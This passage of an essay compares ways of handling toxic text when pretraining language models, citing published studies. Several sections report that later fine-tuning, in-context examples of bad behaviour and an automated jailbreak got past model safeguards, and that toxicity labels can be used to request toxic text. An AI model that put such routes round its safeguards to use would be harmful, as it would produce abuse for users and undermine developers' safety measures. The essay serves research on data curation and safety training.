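A more serious problem for developers is that 4chan is very different from the text that filters usually remove. It is full of slurs and insults, whereas C4's word list removed a great deal of text about medicine, law and politics. Mendu and colleagues also found that the share of toxic pages was only two percentage points higher in Common Crawl than in C4, so dropping the toxicity filters from an ordinary crawl might add less toxic text than the smallest amount of 4chan data in the experiment, which was 5%. On ToxiGen, that amount improved the results of preference training a little under half as much as 10% did.

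The study also had no comparison model trained with extra harmless forum posts, so the benefit could have come from the informal arguments in forum posts rather than from toxicity. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* makes this less likely, because it found that toxic Reddit sentences improved a model's recognition of toxicity but non-toxic ones didn't. However, it didn't test how easily a developer could correct the model.

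Nobody seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model, and related results are mixed. *Safety Pretraining*, which tested several treatments of harmful text in models with 1.7 billion parameters, supports keeping some of it. After safety training and then further training on school maths problems, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model pretrained only on text with the best safety score complied with 43.8%. The second model's corpus was also narrower, which may explain some of the difference, and complying with a harmful request isn't the same as being abusive.

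Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, report results that fit the theory less well. When they replaced toxic passages with non-toxic ones, their models became slightly better at recognising offensive posts, by 2.5% on average. When they removed toxic documents without replacing them, recognition fell by 8%. Some of the harm that other studies attribute to losing toxic text may therefore come from having less text overall. However, their filter removed only the 4% of passages that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, so the training data still contained plenty of milder abuse.

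### The case for removing it

A filter's effect stays with the model, but steering works only while someone applies it. Developers who release base models can't assume that users will do so. In the 4chan experiment, a user who left steering off would get a model with a ToxiGen score of 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the clean model.

Post-training is more durable than steering, but later training can unintentionally weaken its effects. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained on raw text rarely complied with harmful requests straight after its safety training. Further training on harmless school maths nearly quadrupled its rate of compliance with those requests. Later training has less to bring back if the model never learned the behaviour.

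Filters don't seem to stop models from learning to be abusive. Even the strictest filters in earlier experiments left a good deal of toxic output. *Deep Ignorance* took the models from *Safety Pretraining* and tried to undo their safeguards by further training. Filtered models didn't consistently resist this better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour also got past the filtered models' safeguards.

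Jailbreak tests don't show which approach is better. The 4chan study ran an automated attack with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded against the clean model 80% of the time and against the 4chan model 82% of the time. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

### A manner of speaking and a body of knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* reports much better results from filtering a different kind of text. To limit what models knew about biology relevant to weapons, the researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list, which was 8.4% of the documents. The filtered models did poorly on harmless questions used as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

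The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use a passage with the answer when a prompt included one, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter removed.

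Filtering works well for biology but poorly for abuse. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that its success depends on whether the behaviour requires precise knowledge. Technical facts come from a small number of documents, and a model can't easily infer them without training on those documents. Rudeness requires almost no special information. A model trained on novels, court reports and football coverage has already been exposed to most of the words in an insult and to how angry people use them. The researchers offer this explanation as speculation, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of text under the same conditions.

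In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words from a model's training data, then trained it to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. They think the filtered model was separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. A model can't detect insults this way, because the same words also appear in harmless sentences.

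Toxicity filters don't make this useful distinction. They remove pages for their manner, along with any facts on those pages. These facts can include what a slur means, which innocent-looking phrases racists use as code, and how to have sex safely after a hip replacement. If *Deep Ignorance* is right, a model will still pick up much of the manner from the remaining text, but it can learn the facts only if other pages contain them. A filter would therefore do lasting damage to the model's knowledge of facts that appear almost entirely on pages with blocked words, while only partly preventing it from learning the manner.

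### Labelling toxic text

Developers can also leave toxic text in the corpus and label it. Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia divided their corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored the toxicity of each with Perspective. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the toxic passages and a matching non-toxic label before 90% of the least toxic ones. About 65% of the corpus got no label. To steer the trained model away from toxic text, the user or developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

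Averaged over four sets of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, this method lowered toxicity probability by 61%, compared with 17% for the filter that replaced toxic passages. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. In the largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 70% and 20%.

Nearly all of that benefit depends on using the label. Without it, toxicity probability fell by only about 7%, less than with the filter. Anyone can also use the toxic label to request toxic text, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge. The labels may also be imprecise: if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied in 2022, each label describes only the opening lines of a passage of about 1,500 words.

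In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled every sentence instead of removing the toxic ones. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the score. Their models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 with ordinary training. It was 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, when the model trained on labelled text and the output began with the "good" marker. Filtering reduced toxicity almost as much but did more harm to the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. Detoxify both labelled the training data and graded the output, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated.

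Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels could be introduced later in training. They trained models normally on the first half of the data, or the first 90%, and used labels for the rest. Both ended up more toxic than the model trained with labels from the start, and toxicity was higher when the labels started later. This is evidence against keeping toxic text and correcting for it only at the end of training, at least for a very small model.

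The 4chan study tested both of Nvidia's labelling methods (the other one gives a toxicity score instead of a sentence) and got weaker results. Models trained with these methods scored 19.0 and 22.0 on ToxiGen, far below the clean model's 41.4. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 30.1 and 28.3, hardly better than the clean model's 31.2.

### Rewriting it

*Safety Pretraining* tried to keep the information in harmful text but change how it was presented. An eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta rewrote moderately harmful pages in formats such as lessons, podcasts and conversations, with explanations of why the subject is sensitive. For the worst pages, the researchers produced conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and essays about the ethics of the subject. They also inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text. When the trained model writes,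 software drops the half of its possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

They added these treatments one at a time. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after safety training and the further training on maths.

| Training data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
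| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethical essays | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | about 8% |

Adding the marker only after pretraining left the rate at about 30%, which is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when added early.

The refusals and ethical essays, which teach a model how to behave, lowered the rate the most, by 13.6 points. The warning markers lowered it by about another 12. Rewriting alone lowered it by only five points compared with raw text. So the experiment is fairly good evidence for adding lessons about harm, and weaker evidence that rewriting preserves what the original pages contained.

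One of the paper's own examples shows that rewriting toxic text can remove historical facts. The original page is a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. It states that there were three victims and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that some people did "very hurtful things" because of racism. The passage that the paper prints is kinder in tone, but it omits the place, the date, the number of victims and the souvenirs, so a model would learn less history from it.

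Rewriting also replaces the writer's voice. If a filter scored a memoir in African American English (AAE) as harmful, Meta's model would probably rewrite it in standard English, which might preserve the events but not the dialect.

### Masking sentences and words

Another approach lets the model read toxic text without learning to write it. During training, a model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the loss for that token determines how the model changes. Developers can set the loss to zero for toxic tokens and leave them in place:

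training loss = sum over harmless tokens of −log P(token | everything before it)

The toxic tokens are still part of the context the model uses to predict later tokens. In the earlier example of a news article that quotes a minister's insult and explains why she resigned over it, the model isn't trained to produce the insult, but it has to take the insult into account to predict the explanation.

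*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* tested this by continuing to train a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on data that included 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Masking improved the model's recognition of toxic comments more than ordinary training on the same documents did. The paper reports no increase in toxic output, though the original model, which saw none of these documents, still had the lowest toxicity score. The result held after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

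The paper also found that Dolma's own classifier scored 97 million of the 212 million tokens in those rejected documents as clearly harmless and only 34 million as definitely toxic. A filter that deleted whole documents would have removed almost three clearly harmless tokens for each definitely toxic one.

Rathi and Radford applied this to single words, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. They tried masking the loss on medical words, as above, and replacing each medical word with a blank so that the model never saw it. They compared both methods with deleting whole documents, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss on medical text, filtering words damaged the model's knowledge of biology, a related subject they wanted to keep, less than deleting documents did.

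Word filters also removed far more of the medical knowledge than the document filter did. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. For the document filter, the figure was about one 30th. Both gaps grew with model size.

Filtering out toxicity is unlikely to work the same way, because toxicity is harder to identify from single words. Much medical text can be recognized by its vocabulary, and "catheter" is a medical word wherever it appears. But a sentence can be vicious without containing an offensive word, and the harm in a slur depends on who is using it. Toxicity labels are therefore likely to contain more errors than medical ones, and Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made their filter much less effective.

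Coalson and colleagues try to avoid needing word-by-word labels. Their method estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the effect of the tokens that contribute most during training. At best, this made models ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, and three times less toxic than methods such as preference training.

### What each method keeps

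The table shows how the methods differ on the article about the minister, assuming that a classifier has flagged either the insult or the whole article because of it.

| Method | What the model can learn from the article |
|---|---|
| Deleting the document | Nothing |
| Deleting the sentence | Why she resigned, without what she said |
| Labelling | Everything, including how to write the insult |
| Rewriting | The main events, in another model's words |
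| Masking the loss | What she said and why she resigned, with no practice at writing the insult |
| Replacing the words with blanks | Why she resigned, with a gap where the insult was |

Labelling and masking keep the most text, and they take about as much compute as filtering because all three require a classifier to score the whole corpus once. Rewriting takes more compute because a language model has to generate new text, about 100 billion tokens in *Safety Pretraining*. Reweighting can't do the same job because it only gives more influence to documents that remain after filtering.

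None of these methods fixes the classifier's mistakes, but the consequences of a mistake depend on the method. If a classifier scores a harmless page in AAE as toxic, a document filter keeps the model from ever seeing it. With masking, the model would get better at reading the dialect but not at writing it, which might suit people who want a model to understand them without imitating them. Labelling could do more harm than either, because the model would learn to associate AAE with the word "toxic", and a developer who then asked for non-toxic text would also be asking for less AAE.
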